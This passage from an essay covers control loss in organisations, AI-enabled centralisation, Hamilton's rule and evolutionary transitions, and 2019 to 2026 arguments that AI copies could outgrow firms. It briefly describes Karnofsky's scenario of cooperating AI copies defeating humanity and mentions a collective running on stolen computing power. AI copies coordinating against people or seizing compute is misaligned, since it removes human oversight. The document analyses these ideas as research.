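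Economists disagree about how inevitable control loss is. *Control loss and Fayol's gangplanks* uses a network theory of influence to argue that ties between people at the same level can limit it, provided managers keep their influence over their immediate subordinates. Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that effective monitoring could correct errors, so organisations could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, arguing that no copy can be more faithful than the original. This seems to overlook that a worker who receives a garbled instruction can sometimes correct it by reading the original. Software makes this easier, because every agent in a collective can open the same document. However, even an exact copy of an instruction can be ambiguous, and an agent can misread it.

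The same two researchers claim that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. They simulated one boss and one worker exchanging orders and reports, with a little random distortion each time. Control collapsed suddenly in eight of ten runs of 100 decision periods, and in the other two when they ran longer. But it collapsed only after the researchers made the quality of the worker's answers deteriorate faster than the quality of the boss's questions. In an earlier version, where the two were proportional, control varied without collapsing. Bartlett's experiments give some reason to expect the faster deterioration, but they don't establish how strong the effect is in a company. The simulated boss also couldn't learn from outside that something had gone wrong.

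Their argument about groups without bosses matters more for a network of agents. In a small law partnership, each lawyer knows who is free and who understands tax. In a large one, the lawyers have to find out whom to ask, so somebody ends up collecting that information and passing it on. Messages then go through an intermediary again, who can introduce errors even though nobody gives orders.

### When headquarters can know what the shopkeeper knows

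Hayek assumed that people could not pass on much of their local knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens to his argument if AI can record that knowledge and a central office can process it. They use a standard economic theory of ownership, in which owning something matters because contracts can't cover every situation.

Their example is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. A manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, but no contract can specify that effort. If she owns her café, she keeps it even if her relationship with the chain breaks down, so she has more reason to make the effort. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can run them together, which may make her effort worth more.

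The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the parties could join. Three parties can join in six orders. In three of them the manager joins before headquarters and can only produce alone. In one she joins after headquarters but before the other manager, and in the remaining two she joins last. What she adds by joining last is the same whoever owns the cafés, so those two orders don't affect the comparison.

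Let 1 stand for what a little more effort adds when she works with headquarters and has only her own café. Let α be the share of this that she could achieve alone, and λ the factor by which it increases when headquarters directs both cafés. The part of her incentive that depends on ownership is then:

- 1/6 + α/2 if she owns her café;
- λ/6 if headquarters owns both.

Her incentive is stronger under central ownership if λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters' incentive is also stronger under central ownership, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better. If she could achieve 20% alone, the condition holds when running the cafés together increases the value of her effort by more than 60%.

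Hayek's point changes the result if only the manager can hold the local knowledge. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning a second café whose manager isn't taking part, because it doesn't know how to run it. Joint direction no longer has a benefit, so local ownership is better. AI can reverse this by turning local knowledge into records that a company can transfer along with the café. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that a shopkeeper might once have known better than a distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, and that Walmart's analysts can now learn such things from sales data.

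AI also raises the number of places that headquarters can keep track of. If it can process only *K* of *N* cafés, and the managers are alike, the sufficient condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

For 100 cafés and an α of 20%, λ must exceed 12 to justify central control if headquarters can follow 10 of them. The threshold falls to about 2.4 if it can follow 50, and to about 1.2 if it can follow all 100. A central office with capable AI could therefore justify controlling many businesses that today do better under local owners.

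Central control also needs fewer connections. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that *n* units that all deal directly with one another need *n*(*n* − 1) links, counting each direction separately, whereas a hub needs only *n*. For 100 units, that is 9,900 links against 100. A network of agents could avoid many of these links by using a market or a shared noticeboard, but someone then has to run it.

Companies were using computers to move decisions from local managers to headquarters long before modern AI. In the 1980s, headquarters at Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart began connecting its stores to its head office by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of retail sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Brynjolfsson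 and Hitzig also cite research which finds that firms investing heavily in information technology grow larger, more in sales than in staff.

These trends fit the theory but don't confirm it. Firms that were already growing may have bought more computers, and mergers and changes in competition policy can also make an industry more concentrated. A few large retailers can dominate sales while leaving many decisions to their store managers, so market concentration is an imperfect measure of central control. The cookie shops are more direct evidence, but they all belong to one company.

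Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss what could keep decisions local:

- People may keep an advantage in rare situations for which there is little data, in physical skills, and in reading other people.
- A distant controller may react too slowly. A rover on Mars has to make some decisions itself because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive.
- Laws on mergers, privacy and professional licences can prevent central control even where it would be cheaper, and people may want a human judge or doctor whatever the cost.
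- Knowledge can also move outwards. If AI makes headquarters' expertise easy to copy, an independent café owner could use it too.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect central control to increase overall, though perhaps not steadily, since local decisions are especially useful in turbulent times. Their result favours a large company that uses AI over a network of independent agents. If agents replaced the café managers, the case for local ownership might weaken further, because software may not need to own a café to work hard. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that contracts between machines would be incomplete too, so agents far from the centre might still need the right to decide what to do when something unforeseen happens.

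### Why good companies don't multiply

Computers can now solve planning problems with millions of variables, so a shortage of computing power is a weaker explanation than it was for why companies stop growing. The essayist Gwern Branwen offers another explanation in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, which is that companies don't evolve as organisms do. Evolution needs variation, selection and replication. Companies vary, and markets select among them, but a successful company can't copy itself accurately. A new subsidiary or spun-off division may lack what made the parent good, because it has different people and the old team's effective habits aren't written down anywhere.

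Branwen argues that if companies could replicate like bacteria, the descendants of one superb company would have taken over whole industries by now. Instead, companies differ greatly in efficiency for long periods, and successful ones tend to become sluggish with age. He even says that, aside from new technology, an average company seems little more efficient than one of 50 years ago.

Companies can copy the parts of themselves that they manage to write down. Mrs. Fields could open another shop and have it follow the same baking schedule, and a restaurant chain can copy a kitchen. Good judgment about which products to develop is much harder to copy. AI agents could make this easier, since an owner can copy a trained model exactly, and from 2019 onwards several writers have argued from this that AI copies would escape the limits on firms. But copying a company's staff doesn't copy its customers,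 contracts or reputation.

Branwen also argues that bankruptcy is an accurate sign that a company's plans were wrong, but that companies can learn very little from it. A company makes a huge number of decisions over many years, and at the end it learns only whether it survived, not whether the wrong accountant or the wrong city ruined it. Managers therefore rely on faster internal measures, such as the number of people who use a product each day. These can be misleading, because a company can gain users every month while losing money on each one.

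He compares this to an experiment in which DeepMind, an AI company, trained 30 agents to play a team game of capture the flag. The agents learned quickly from points within each match, but an agent could collect points and still lose. The researchers therefore also selected agents by whether they won, which was a slower signal, and adjusted the internal rewards to favor winning. In the same way, a company can plan internally however it likes, but its products must eventually bring in more than they cost.

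On this view, better planners still need an outside check, because they can pursue the wrong measure faster. Agents inside a company face this check through the company's accounts. A collective that ran on donated or stolen computing power would not face it, and could spend a long time doing work that nobody wanted.

Profit and loss are a rough check even on companies. Branwen notes that a large corporation such as Sears may take decades to fail, and that some big firms survive on monopoly power or favorable regulation. Profit also measures only what customers will pay, so a company can stay profitable while harming people who aren't its customers. A collective of agents with steady revenue could do the same.

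## 1964 onwards: how evolution made wholes out of cooperating parts

Companies use wages, contracts and supervision to hold together people with different aims. The trillions of cells in a human body cooperate without any of these, even though nearly all of them die without leaving descendants outside the body. A worker honeybee usually raises the queen's offspring and has none of her own. Natural selection favours traits that leave more copies of themselves in the next generation, so it isn't obvious why any organism would give up reproducing. Darwin suggested that sterile workers pass on their traits through fertile relatives, but until the 1960s biologists had almost no mathematical theory of how this could work.

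### Hamilton's rule

Hamilton (1964) explained in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* how a gene can spread either by helping its carrier to reproduce or by making its carrier help others that have the same gene. He combined the two effects in a quantity he named inclusive fitness. It is the number of offspring an individual would have if its neighbours neither helped nor harmed it, plus the individual's own effects on its neighbours' reproduction, each multiplied by relatedness. Relatedness is how much more likely two organisms are to share a gene than two drawn at random from the population. It is 1 for clones, one-half for full siblings, one-quarter for half-siblings, one-eighth for cousins and close to zero for strangers.

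Biologists usually shorten the theory to Hamilton's rule. Selection favours helping when

*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and *r* is their relatedness. Suppose helping costs two offspring and gives the recipient three. Between clones, *rb* is 1 × 3 = 3, which exceeds 2, so a gene for helping spreads. Between full siblings, *rb* is only 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't. The sibling would have to gain more than four offspring, and a cousin more than sixteen.

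The rule gives the condition under which carriers of a gene for helping have more offspring than average. *The purpose of adaptation* derives it by splitting the statistical association between an individual's genes and its reproductive success into two parts. The individual's own helping lowers its success by *c*. Its partner's helping raises it by *b*, but this counts only to the extent that carriers of the gene tend to have partners who also carry it. That tendency is *r*, so the total is *rb* − *c*, and helping spreads when the total is positive. Here *r* measures how well one individual's genes predict another's, compared with the population average. Two human strangers share most of their DNA but have an *r* of about zero, because each shares just as much with the average person.

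Helping a sibling breed has a higher threshold than helping a parent breed. When an animal helps its sister, it raises nieces and nephews, which are half as closely related to it as its own offspring, so it needs to raise more than two for each offspring it gives up. When it helps its parents, it raises full siblings, provided both parents are the same. Full siblings are as closely related to it as its own offspring, so it only needs to raise more than one for each offspring it gives up. If the mother mates equally with two males, the average relatedness between her young drops from 0.5 to 0.375, and the helper must raise at least 1.33 siblings for each offspring it gives up. A mother's faithfulness therefore strongly affects whether her young should stay and help her.

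Close relatedness alone isn't enough to produce a sterile caste. Critics of Hamilton's approach point out that many species reproduce by cloning, yet very few have evolved such a caste. Hamilton's rule allows for this, because a clone gains nothing by helping when *b* is small, as it would be if each animal could feed itself just as well alone. The critics also proposed a different genetic model in which relatedness seemed not to matter, but other biologists expanded the model and found that relatedness did matter.

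### Joining like with like, or unlike with unlike

In 1995, John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry argued that a small number of "major transitions" shaped the history of life, mostly by merging smaller units into larger wholes. According to *Cancer and intercellular cooperation*, their list includes the joining of separate replicating molecules into chromosomes, the origin of cells with a nucleus, the origin of animals, plants and fungi, the formation of colonies, and the change from primate to human societies.

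Many biologists now use a shorter list that includes only the cases in which a new kind of individual appeared, an approach described in *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants*. It leaves out changes in how living things store and pass on information, such as the evolution of language, which were on the original list. Four cases are uncontroversial: the first primitive cell, the first cell with a nucleus, multicellular life, and eusociality, the way of life of ants and honeybees, in which some members of a colony reproduce and others work.

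West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, set two tests for such a transition. The members must have become unable to reproduce outside the group, and conflict inside it must be low enough for biologists to treat the group as a single organism. Many impressive forms of cooperation fail at least one test:

| Group | Do members depend on it to reproduce? | Is conflict inside negligible? |
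|---|---|---|
| Leaf-cutter ants, honeybees | Yes | Yes |
| *Melipona* bees | Yes | No |
| Social aphids | No | Yes |
| Slime moulds that gather from separate cells | No | No |
| Gut microbes and their hosts | No | No |
| Humans | No | No |

Social aphids have soldiers, but a queen can still breed without them. *Melipona* bees can't live alone, but 5–14% of the young females develop as would-be queens, far more than the colony can use. Human societies are the last item on Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list, but they fail both tests, so under this definition they don't belong there.

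The biologist David Queller divided the transitions into two types. In a fraternal transition, the members are relatives of the same kind, such as the cells of an animal. In an egalitarian transition, they are unrelated partners, such as the two microbes that merged to produce the first cell with a nucleus. One became the main cell and the other its mitochondria, the small bodies that release energy from food. Queller (2000) argued in *Relatedness and the fraternal major transitions* that high relatedness made both cooperation and the reproductive division of labour possible in animals and insect colonies.

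Relatives and partners of different kinds also benefit from joining in different ways. Relatives start out alike, so they have to gain something from numbers before they can gain from specialising. For example, a clump of identical cells may be too big for a predator to swallow. Partners of different kinds can trade skills from the beginning. Aphids feed on sap that lacks some nutrients, and *Buchnera* bacteria living inside them make the missing ones. But such partners don't share genes that would align their interests, so something else has to keep one from exploiting the other.

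### What keeps the parts together

An animal begins as one fertilised egg, so all its cells are clones except for new mutations. A mutation that makes a liver cell divide selfishly can harm that animal, but its offspring don't inherit the mutation because they grow from new eggs. If animals instead grew from a handful of cells taken from all over the parent, a selfish lineage could pass from parent to offspring and become more common each generation. An insect colony founded by one queen who mated with one male has a weaker version of the same protection.

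**Division of labour that ends solitary reproduction.** Specialising increases total output when doing more of a job makes an individual better at it. Suppose two cells each have one unit of effort to divide between swimming and reproducing, and a cell's output in each job is the square of the effort it puts in. If both cells split their effort evenly, each job yields 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If one only swims and the other only reproduces, each job yields 1. If output is instead the square root of effort, generalists do better, getting 1.41 from each job while specialists get 1. Specialising is the better strategy in some cyanobacteria, where some cells photosynthesise and others fix nitrogen, because the oxygen from photosynthesis would destroy the nitrogen-fixing enzyme.

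Specialists can then lose abilities they no longer use. The queens of the more advanced termites can't raise their young without workers, and the workers can't breed. Abilities can also be lost by chance, as when small populations of bacteria living inside a host lose mildly useful genes through genetic drift and come to rely on the host for whatever those genes did. West and colleagues note that biologists have done almost no work on why particular abilities disappear.

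Honeybee workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers usually find and destroy these eggs. The way bees inherit genes explains this policing. A worker has a relatedness of 0.5 to her own sons, 0.25 to her brothers, and 0.375 to the sons of a full sister. If the queen has mated once, a worker is more closely related to her sisters' sons than to the queen's sons, and would gain nothing genetically by destroying her sisters' eggs.

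When the queen mates with several males, many of the workers are only half-sisters, and a worker's relatedness to a half-sister's son is 0.125. With *n* equally successful fathers, her average relatedness to the workers' sons is 0.125 + 0.25/*n*, which is 0.25 with two fathers and 0.15 with ten. Once there are more than two fathers, the average worker does better by destroying other workers' eggs and raising the queen's. In honeybees this policing works so well that workers gain little by laying eggs, and selection has favoured workers that don't lay them.

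Biologists disagree about how much policing mattered in the transitions themselves. West and colleagues think it usually played a minor part, because multicellularity and eusociality began in clonal groups or monogamous families, where there was little or no competition to suppress. Complete policing is also hard to evolve, since each increase in enforcement tends to bring less benefit than the last. *Collective action in the fraternal transitions* gives coercion a much larger role. It starts from the fact that so many members of a body or big colony do the same job that losing one makes almost no difference. The benefit *b* of any one worker's effort may therefore be close to zero, and Hamilton's rule doesn't easily explain why she keeps working. Coercion could explain it by making idleness or private reproduction useless. The two views may apply to different stages, with relatedness getting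 a group started and coercion allowing it to become very large.

**Shared reproductive fate.** Unrelated partners can evolve to cooperate if neither can reproduce without the other. *Buchnera* bacteria pass from a mother aphid to her young, so a bacterium that harms its aphid also harms its own chance of reproducing. Microbes that can move to a new host depend less on the health of the old one. Across a range of bacterial lineages, the change from parasite to helpful partner has been associated with losing the ability to spread between unrelated hosts. Where partners still move between hosts, the host often has to reward or punish them. Legumes feed the more cooperative bacteria in their roots, and squid that house luminous bacteria expel those that fail to glow.

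Even mitochondria don't depend on all of their host's reproduction, because they generally pass to offspring through egg cells and not through pollen or sperm. A mitochondrial gene that stops a plant from making pollen can therefore spread if it leads the plant to make a few more seeds, even though the plant can no longer father offspring.

### When a group counts as a superorganism

A group isn't necessarily a superorganism just because competition with other groups has made it more cooperative, as an invented example shows. There are two groups of ten animals. The first has eight cooperators and two cheats, and the second has two cooperators and eight cheats. In a group where a fraction *f* cooperate, each cheat leaves 10 + 10*f* offspring and each cooperator leaves two fewer.

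In the first group, the eight cooperators leave 16 offspring each and the two cheats leave 18 each, so the cooperators' share falls from 80% of the parents to 78% of the young. In the second group, the cooperators leave 10 each and the cheats 12, so the cooperators' share falls from 20% to 17%. Across both groups, however, the cooperators' share rises from 50% to 52.9%, because the first group, which has more cooperators, leaves 164 young and the second leaves 116.

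The geneticist George Price devised an equation that separates these effects. If *w* is reproductive success relative to the population average and *p* is the frequency of a gene, then:

change in average *p* = cov(*w*, *p*) between groups + average of cov(*w*, *p*) within groups.

The covariance is positive when groups or individuals with more of the gene also reproduce more. In the example, differences between groups add about 5.1 percentage points and differences within groups subtract about 2.3, leaving a rise of about 2.8 points.

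In *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), Gardner and Grafen argued that a positive first term doesn't make a group an organism. Biologists treat an animal as if it were trying to maximise its fitness because natural selection produces traits that fit that description. Treating a group the same way is justified only if selection pushes its traits towards whatever leaves the group with the most offspring. This fails in the example because selection inside each group keeps adding cheats, even though the group would do best with none.

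They made the idea exact with six links between the mathematics of selection and the mathematics of a maximising agent. Two of the links, for instance, are that no new gene can spread when every group is already doing as well as possible, and that some new gene can spread when all the groups are doing equally badly. The number of links that hold depends on what happens inside the groups:

- In clonal groups, all six hold.
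- In groups that completely suppress differences in their members' expected reproduction, four hold.
- In groups whose members differ genetically and compete, none hold.

Perfect policing gives a weaker result than cloning because it is harder to evolve improvements that require several members to change together. Suppose a policed group would do better if one member had gene A and another had gene B. Both genes are rare at first, so they will hardly ever appear in the same group, and the combination may never spread. In a clonal group, every member has the same genes, so a single mutation in the founder can change all of them at once.

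A superorganism doesn't need a sterile caste, since a clonal group qualifies without one. Having a sterile caste isn't sufficient either, because sterile workers can still be in conflict with their queen over how many males the colony should raise. Policing can't have evolved for the good of the superorganism, because there is no superorganism until policing or cloning has removed the conflict. A worker bee that eats another worker's egg is serving her own genetic interests, which needn't match the colony's.

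The 2009 model didn't properly cover ants and bees, because it treated all members of a group as interchangeable. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) models colonies with one queen who breeds and any number of workers who never do. Nobody competes with the queen, so there is no selection within the colony. All six links hold if the queen's genes determine how the colony behaves. If the workers' genes have some control, at least one link can become empty unless the workers and queen are related. If they were unrelated, the workers' genes would shape the colony but not resemble the genes the queen passes on, so selection on colonies couldn't improve the colonies.

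These are idealised models, and no real species has zero competition inside its groups. Gardner and Grafen accept this and suggest calling a group a superorganism when the remaining competition is too weak to affect most of its traits. They think honeybee colonies qualify but most social species don't. Whether a group qualifies can even vary from trait to trait. In the ant *Formica exsecta*, the colony acts as a unit when it forages or clears away waste, but its queen and workers conflict over the ratio of males to females.

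### Experiments and comparisons

The natural transitions happened too long ago for anyone to observe, so biologists have tried to produce the early stages in the laboratory. Ratcliff and colleagues (2012) grew single-celled baker's yeast in tubes of liquid and repeatedly moved only the fastest-sinking yeast to fresh tubes. Clusters sink faster than single cells, so mutants whose daughter cells stayed attached to their mothers soon took over. These mutants formed branched clusters that look like snowflakes. A cluster reproduces when a branch breaks off. Because each branch grew from one cell, the cells in a new cluster are nearly clones, although nobody selected for that.

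Bozdag and colleagues (2023) continued the selection for much longer. In populations growing without oxygen, the clusters became large enough to see with the naked eye. Their cells had grown longer and their branches had tangled, so a cluster held together even after many bonds between cells had snapped.

These experiments are good evidence that the first step, forming a clonal group, can be quick and need little genetic novelty. They are weaker evidence about the later steps of specialising and becoming dependent. The researchers also created the conditions that made large size an advantage, and yeast has multicellular relatives among the fungi, so it may have been better prepared to become multicellular than the single-celled ancestors of animals were.

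Researchers can delete an ability from computer programs that copy themselves and see whether it mattered. In earlier experiments by Goldsby and colleagues, each group of digital cells lived in its own walled-off space, so the researchers had decided in advance what counted as an organism. Moreno and Ofria (2021), in *Exploring Evolved Multicellular Life Histories in a Open-Ended Digital Evolution System*, removed the walls. Their cells lived on a shared grid and collected a resource. A cell with enough of it could place a copy of itself on a neighbouring square, destroying any cell already there. The parent cell could keep the copy in its family group or expel it to found a new one.

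The researchers ran four versions. In two, medium-sized round groups collected more per cell, and in the other two, group size and shape didn't affect how much cells collected. One version of each kind also let groups contain smaller groups. In all four, cells evolved to reproduce less in the interior of their group, where a new cell would have to destroy a relative, and to share more with family than with unrelated neighbours. So cooperation evolved even when groups got no reward for having a particular size or shape.

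They then disabled one ability at a time in some of the evolved strains. Strains that couldn't send messages, share resources, or sense how much their neighbours had stored each lost all 20 of their contests against the intact version. Messaging made sharing less even, which may have helped by letting some cells save up. About 18% of cells in the intact strain had enough stored to reproduce, compared with 6% in the strain that couldn't send messages. They also disabled the regular patterns of cells in one strain, which looked like a body plan, but found no sign that the patterns had helped it.

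Moreno and Ofria had given their cells a reliable way to recognise family members, and most of what evolved depended on it. The researchers looked for three traits typical of multicellular bodies: resource sharing, limits on reproduction and cells that kill themselves. A cell can show all three and still be able to live alone, so the results are stronger evidence for cooperation between relatives than for a completed transition to multicellular life.

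Comparisons between living species give the best evidence about which conditions matter. Fisher and colleagues (2013) compared multicellular species whose groups are clones with species whose groups can include unrelated cells. The clonal species had more cell types and were more likely to have sterile cells and to be unable to live as single cells. West and colleagues make the stronger claim that every lineage that became permanently multicellular did so through daughter cells staying together after dividing, rather than through separate cells gathering.

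Social insects fit the same theory. Hughes and colleagues (2008) reconstructed the mating habits of the ancestors of eusocial bees, wasps and ants to test whether close relatedness was a cause of eusociality or, as some biologists had suggested, a result of it. In every lineage they examined, queens originally mated with a single male, and mating with several came later. Hamilton's theory predicts this order, because when a queen mates with only one male, siblings are as valuable to her workers as offspring. The order also fits the evidence on policing, which becomes worthwhile for workers only after queens start to mate with several males.

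Comparisons like these can't rule out that some other feature of clonal or monogamous species was responsible. The conditions look close to necessary, but they are clearly not sufficient, because most species that meet them never made a transition.

### Cancer and slime moulds

A body's cells start as clones, but mutations accumulate as they divide. If a healthy cell leaves one descendant on average each time the tissue renews itself, and a mutant leaves 1.1, the mutant will have nearly 14,000 descendants after 100 renewals. Selection inside the body favours the mutant in the short run, even though the resulting tumour may kill the body and die with it.

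*Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression* notes that cancer researchers have borrowed terms from the study of insect societies, calling cancer cells cheaters and the body's defences against them policing. Damaged cells often destroy themselves, and the immune system kills some of those that don't. Selection on whole bodies has favoured these defences, but it has less effect on cancers that appear after an animal has finished breeding, so evolution has limited cancer without eliminating it. Cancer rarely threatens the species, because a tumour almost always dies with its host and the next generation starts from a single cell.

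Cellular slime moulds are vulnerable much earlier. *Dictyostelium* cells live alone in the soil and eat bacteria. In harsh conditions, thousands of them gather, crawl together as a slug and form a stalk with spores at the top. The stalk cells die, and the spores may reach somewhere better. Since the cells come from the surrounding soil, the group can include several unrelated strains. A strain that puts more of its cells into the spores and fewer into the stalk gains at the others' expense, but no stalk would form if every strain did this.

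Slime moulds have some protection against cheats. Cells can favour their own kin, and those becoming spores release a chemical that stops stalk cells from switching to become spores too. The cells in a group can also be very closely related. Even so, these species still spend most of their lives as single cells. High relatedness in most groups protects less reliably than a life cycle that begins with one cell, because cheats can survive wherever strains mix, and cells that can go back to living alone never become completely dependent on the group.

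Conflict may therefore matter more at some points in a transition than at others. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* finds that when multicellular life began, its genetically identical cells probably had no conflicts until mutations produced them. Insect families, whose members are never genetically identical, had conflicts from the start, such as over who would replace the founding queen.

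### Did mitochondria make complex life possible?

Animals, plants, fungi and many single-celled organisms are eukaryotes, meaning their cells have a nucleus. These cells are usually much larger and more complicated than bacteria, and biologists disagree about whether mitochondria were the reason.

Nick Lane and William Martin argue that mitochondria gave cells the energy they needed to become complex. Bacteria produce most of their usable energy at the membrane around the cell. If a bacterium became ten times as wide, it would have a hundred times as much membrane but a thousand times as much volume to supply. Mitochondria solve this problem by putting energy-producing membranes inside the cell. Each mitochondrion keeps a few genes to control its own membrane and has lost the rest or transferred them to the nucleus, so the cell doesn't spend energy maintaining a full bacterial genome in each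 one. On their view, a eukaryote has far more energy per gene than a bacterium, enough to support the thousands of extra genes and proteins that complex cells need.

Michael Lynch and Georgi Marinov reject the idea of an energy barrier. They calculate the share of a cell's lifetime energy budget that a gene uses, and find that this share shrinks as cells get larger, in bacteria and eukaryotes alike. An extra gene is therefore a lighter burden for a larger cell, whether or not it has mitochondria. They also find that eukaryotes don't have unusually high energy budgets for their size. They argue that genomes grew partly because eukaryotes tend to have smaller populations, in which selection is too weak to remove DNA that is only a slight burden.

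Part of the disagreement is over what to measure. Energy per gene favours Lane and Martin, because eukaryotic cells are large and have large energy budgets. The share of a cell's energy budget that an extra gene uses favours Lynch and Marinov, and it is closer to what natural selection acts on. However, their calculation doesn't explain why bacteria have so rarely become large and complex, if energy didn't prevent it. If Lane and Martin are right, complex life couldn't evolve until one unlikely merger between unrelated partners, whereas on Lynch and Marinov's account the merger was one event among several and its timing may be partly a coincidence.

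### How often the transitions happened

Estimates of how many times multicellularity evolved independently range from 13 to 25, with at least 25 origins if any clump of cells counts. Far fewer lineages became as complex as animals and land plants. Eusociality has also evolved repeatedly, including in ants, bees, wasps, termites, an ambrosia beetle, some shrimps that live inside sponges, and mole rats, but it remains rare among animal species.

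Mergers between unlike partners vary much more. As far as anyone knows, the eukaryotic cell arose only once, and all living eukaryotes descend from an ancestor that had mitochondria. Eukaryotes have captured photosynthetic bacteria and made them a permanent part of the cell at least twice, once in the ancestor of plants and most algae and once in an amoeba called *Paulinella*. Other eukaryotes acquired photosynthesis several times by engulfing algae.

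A single origin is hard to interpret. The merger may have been extremely improbable, it may have happened several times with only one line surviving, or the first eukaryotes may have filled the niches that later ones would have needed. Failed attempts leave few traces, so we can't use the known transitions to estimate how likely a cooperating group is to complete one. Some lineages have also lost partners they had absorbed. A few parasites no longer have mitochondria, and several groups have lost the organelles that carried out photosynthesis.

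The lineages that never joined into anything larger include nearly all bacteria and archaea and a large share of eukaryotes, though nobody has a full count. After roughly 3.5 billion years of evolution, they still live in almost every habitat on Earth, including inside animals. Free-living relatives of the bacterium that became the mitochondrion are still common in soil and the sea.

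## 2019 to 2026: the arguments that AI copies would outgrow firms

Cells in an animal cooperate largely because they are clones, and AI copies all run the same trained model. Since 2019, several writers have argued that companies staffed by AI copies could grow far larger than any company today. The 2019 argument starts from the costs that stop human companies growing and includes no comparison with cells or ants.

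### Workers who all want what the owner wants

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, imagined a company run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The argument has four premises:

- In many industries size brings savings, for example because a bigger company spreads its fixed costs over more sales.
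- The cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, and at some size it cancels those savings.
- Almost all of that cost comes from people wanting different things.
- Copies of an AGI that tries to do what one person wants all have the same aims.

Dai concluded that such companies would grow much bigger. Looking only at efficiency, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't control the whole economy. This is version A of the claim, since the copies still work for a person who owns the company.

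One of the savings Dai lists comes from merging monopolies in different industries. Suppose one company has a monopoly on a battery that costs $20 to make, and another has a monopoly on a toy that needs one battery and has no other costs. At a price of *P* dollars, customers buy 100 − *P* toys. The battery maker earns most by charging $60 per battery. The toy maker then earns most by charging $80 per toy, so it sells 20 toys and the two companies make $1,200 between them. A merged company would charge $60 per toy, sell 40 toys and make $1,600. Customers and owners would both gain, but in human firms the extra bureaucracy can cost more than the merger saves.

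Nick Bostrom had made a similar argument in *Superintelligence*, noting that an AI with perfectly loyal parts has no disgruntled employees for a rival to poach. Carl Shulman had applied the idea to software copies of human brains. Dai expected AGI copies to form larger groups than these brain copies would, because a company that copied the best human mind for each job would still employ minds with different values.

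The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found Dai's argument compelling but raised a problem that shared aims don't solve. In his own experience of large companies, the plan was too large and complicated for him to understand, even though he wasn't at odds with it. Dai answered with an idea from the economist Robin Hanson, in which each division works almost like a separate business and the chief executive steps in only when coordinating them is worthwhile. Shah replied that the company would then lose the information it gets from seeing which firms fail. Dai suggested keeping separate accounts for each division so that the company could close divisions that lost money. Shah thought this was a good point, though he had pictured each division as a monopoly, which would leave the company with no other supplier.

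By the end, Shah was more convinced that conflicting aims cost companies more than the other problems do. Dai was still unsure, because Hanson had said that even people with identical values can coordinate badly. Williamson had made the same point about control loss. Dai's argument is a good reason to expect one limit on company size to weaken, but it doesn't show that the remaining limits are small.

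Shah also thought the law would stop companies from becoming too powerful, so he worried more about governments. Dai replied that a country that put its whole economy under one AGI might outgrow the others and press them to do the same. Shah answered that inefficient firms go bankrupt, and asked what would make an inefficient country disappear. Dai noted that many Western intellectuals had once expected Soviet planning to outperform markets, and conceded that this was also a warning about using theory to predict the future.

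Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, doubted that coordination costs would matter much compared with differences in intelligence between AGIs. He may be right if one company has a much better model than its rivals, but when every company can rent the same models, differences in how well they coordinate them become more important. Ngo also pointed out that if every AGI served the same person, that person would in effect be a dictator, and it would be hard to persuade people to accept this.

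### How much a group adds, and how many copies could run

In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), Ngo assumes that owners will copy any useful AGI many times, and that copies doing research will do better if they share what they find. Since a cooperating group can do more than any one member, he concludes that people should assess the abilities of the whole group, which he calls a collective AGI. He writes that humans became a problem for chimpanzees because millions of humans built up a culture, not because of one brilliant human.

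All three versions of the claim need this step, but it doesn't favour any of them. A corporation is also a group, so we can't infer that a group of agents would beat a group of people just because groups beat individuals.

Ngo also doubted that every member would have the same aims. If developers train each agent on its own rewards, the agents may cooperate only when it suits them, and the group may be less single-minded than one AGI of equal ability. Retraining the group could also be difficult. An agent that starts learning a new skill may get in the others' way, which lowers everyone's score and teaches it to stop trying. But a group can rewrite its own rules for sharing information, which is easier than redesigning a brain.

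In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky estimated how many copies of an AI could run at once. His main premise is that training a model takes far more computing than running it. He assumed that the first human-level AI would need 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The computing used in training could then run one copy for 10³⁰/10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could also run about 300 million copies for a year, which is over 1,000 times the staff of Google and roughly 6% of the world's working-age population.

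Karnofsky's estimate of how many AI copies could run depends on two uncertain figures: the computing used to train the model and the computing needed to run each copy. If a copy needed 100 times as much computing to run, the same resources would support three million copies for a year, about the combined workforce of a few of the largest companies. The owner would also have to stop training new models on that hardware. Karnofsky was writing about AIs that attack humanity, and he assumed that they would cooperate. His estimate supports only one premise of the claim that AI copies could outcompete corporations, which is that labour could become very plentiful.

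In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that that supply could grow tenfold a year. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from cheaper hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from better algorithms, then round the result down. At that rate, ten billion AI instances could run after ten years for every one that can run today. They stress that each factor is uncertain and that investment in particular can't keep growing that fast indefinitely.

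### A company run by copies of its best people

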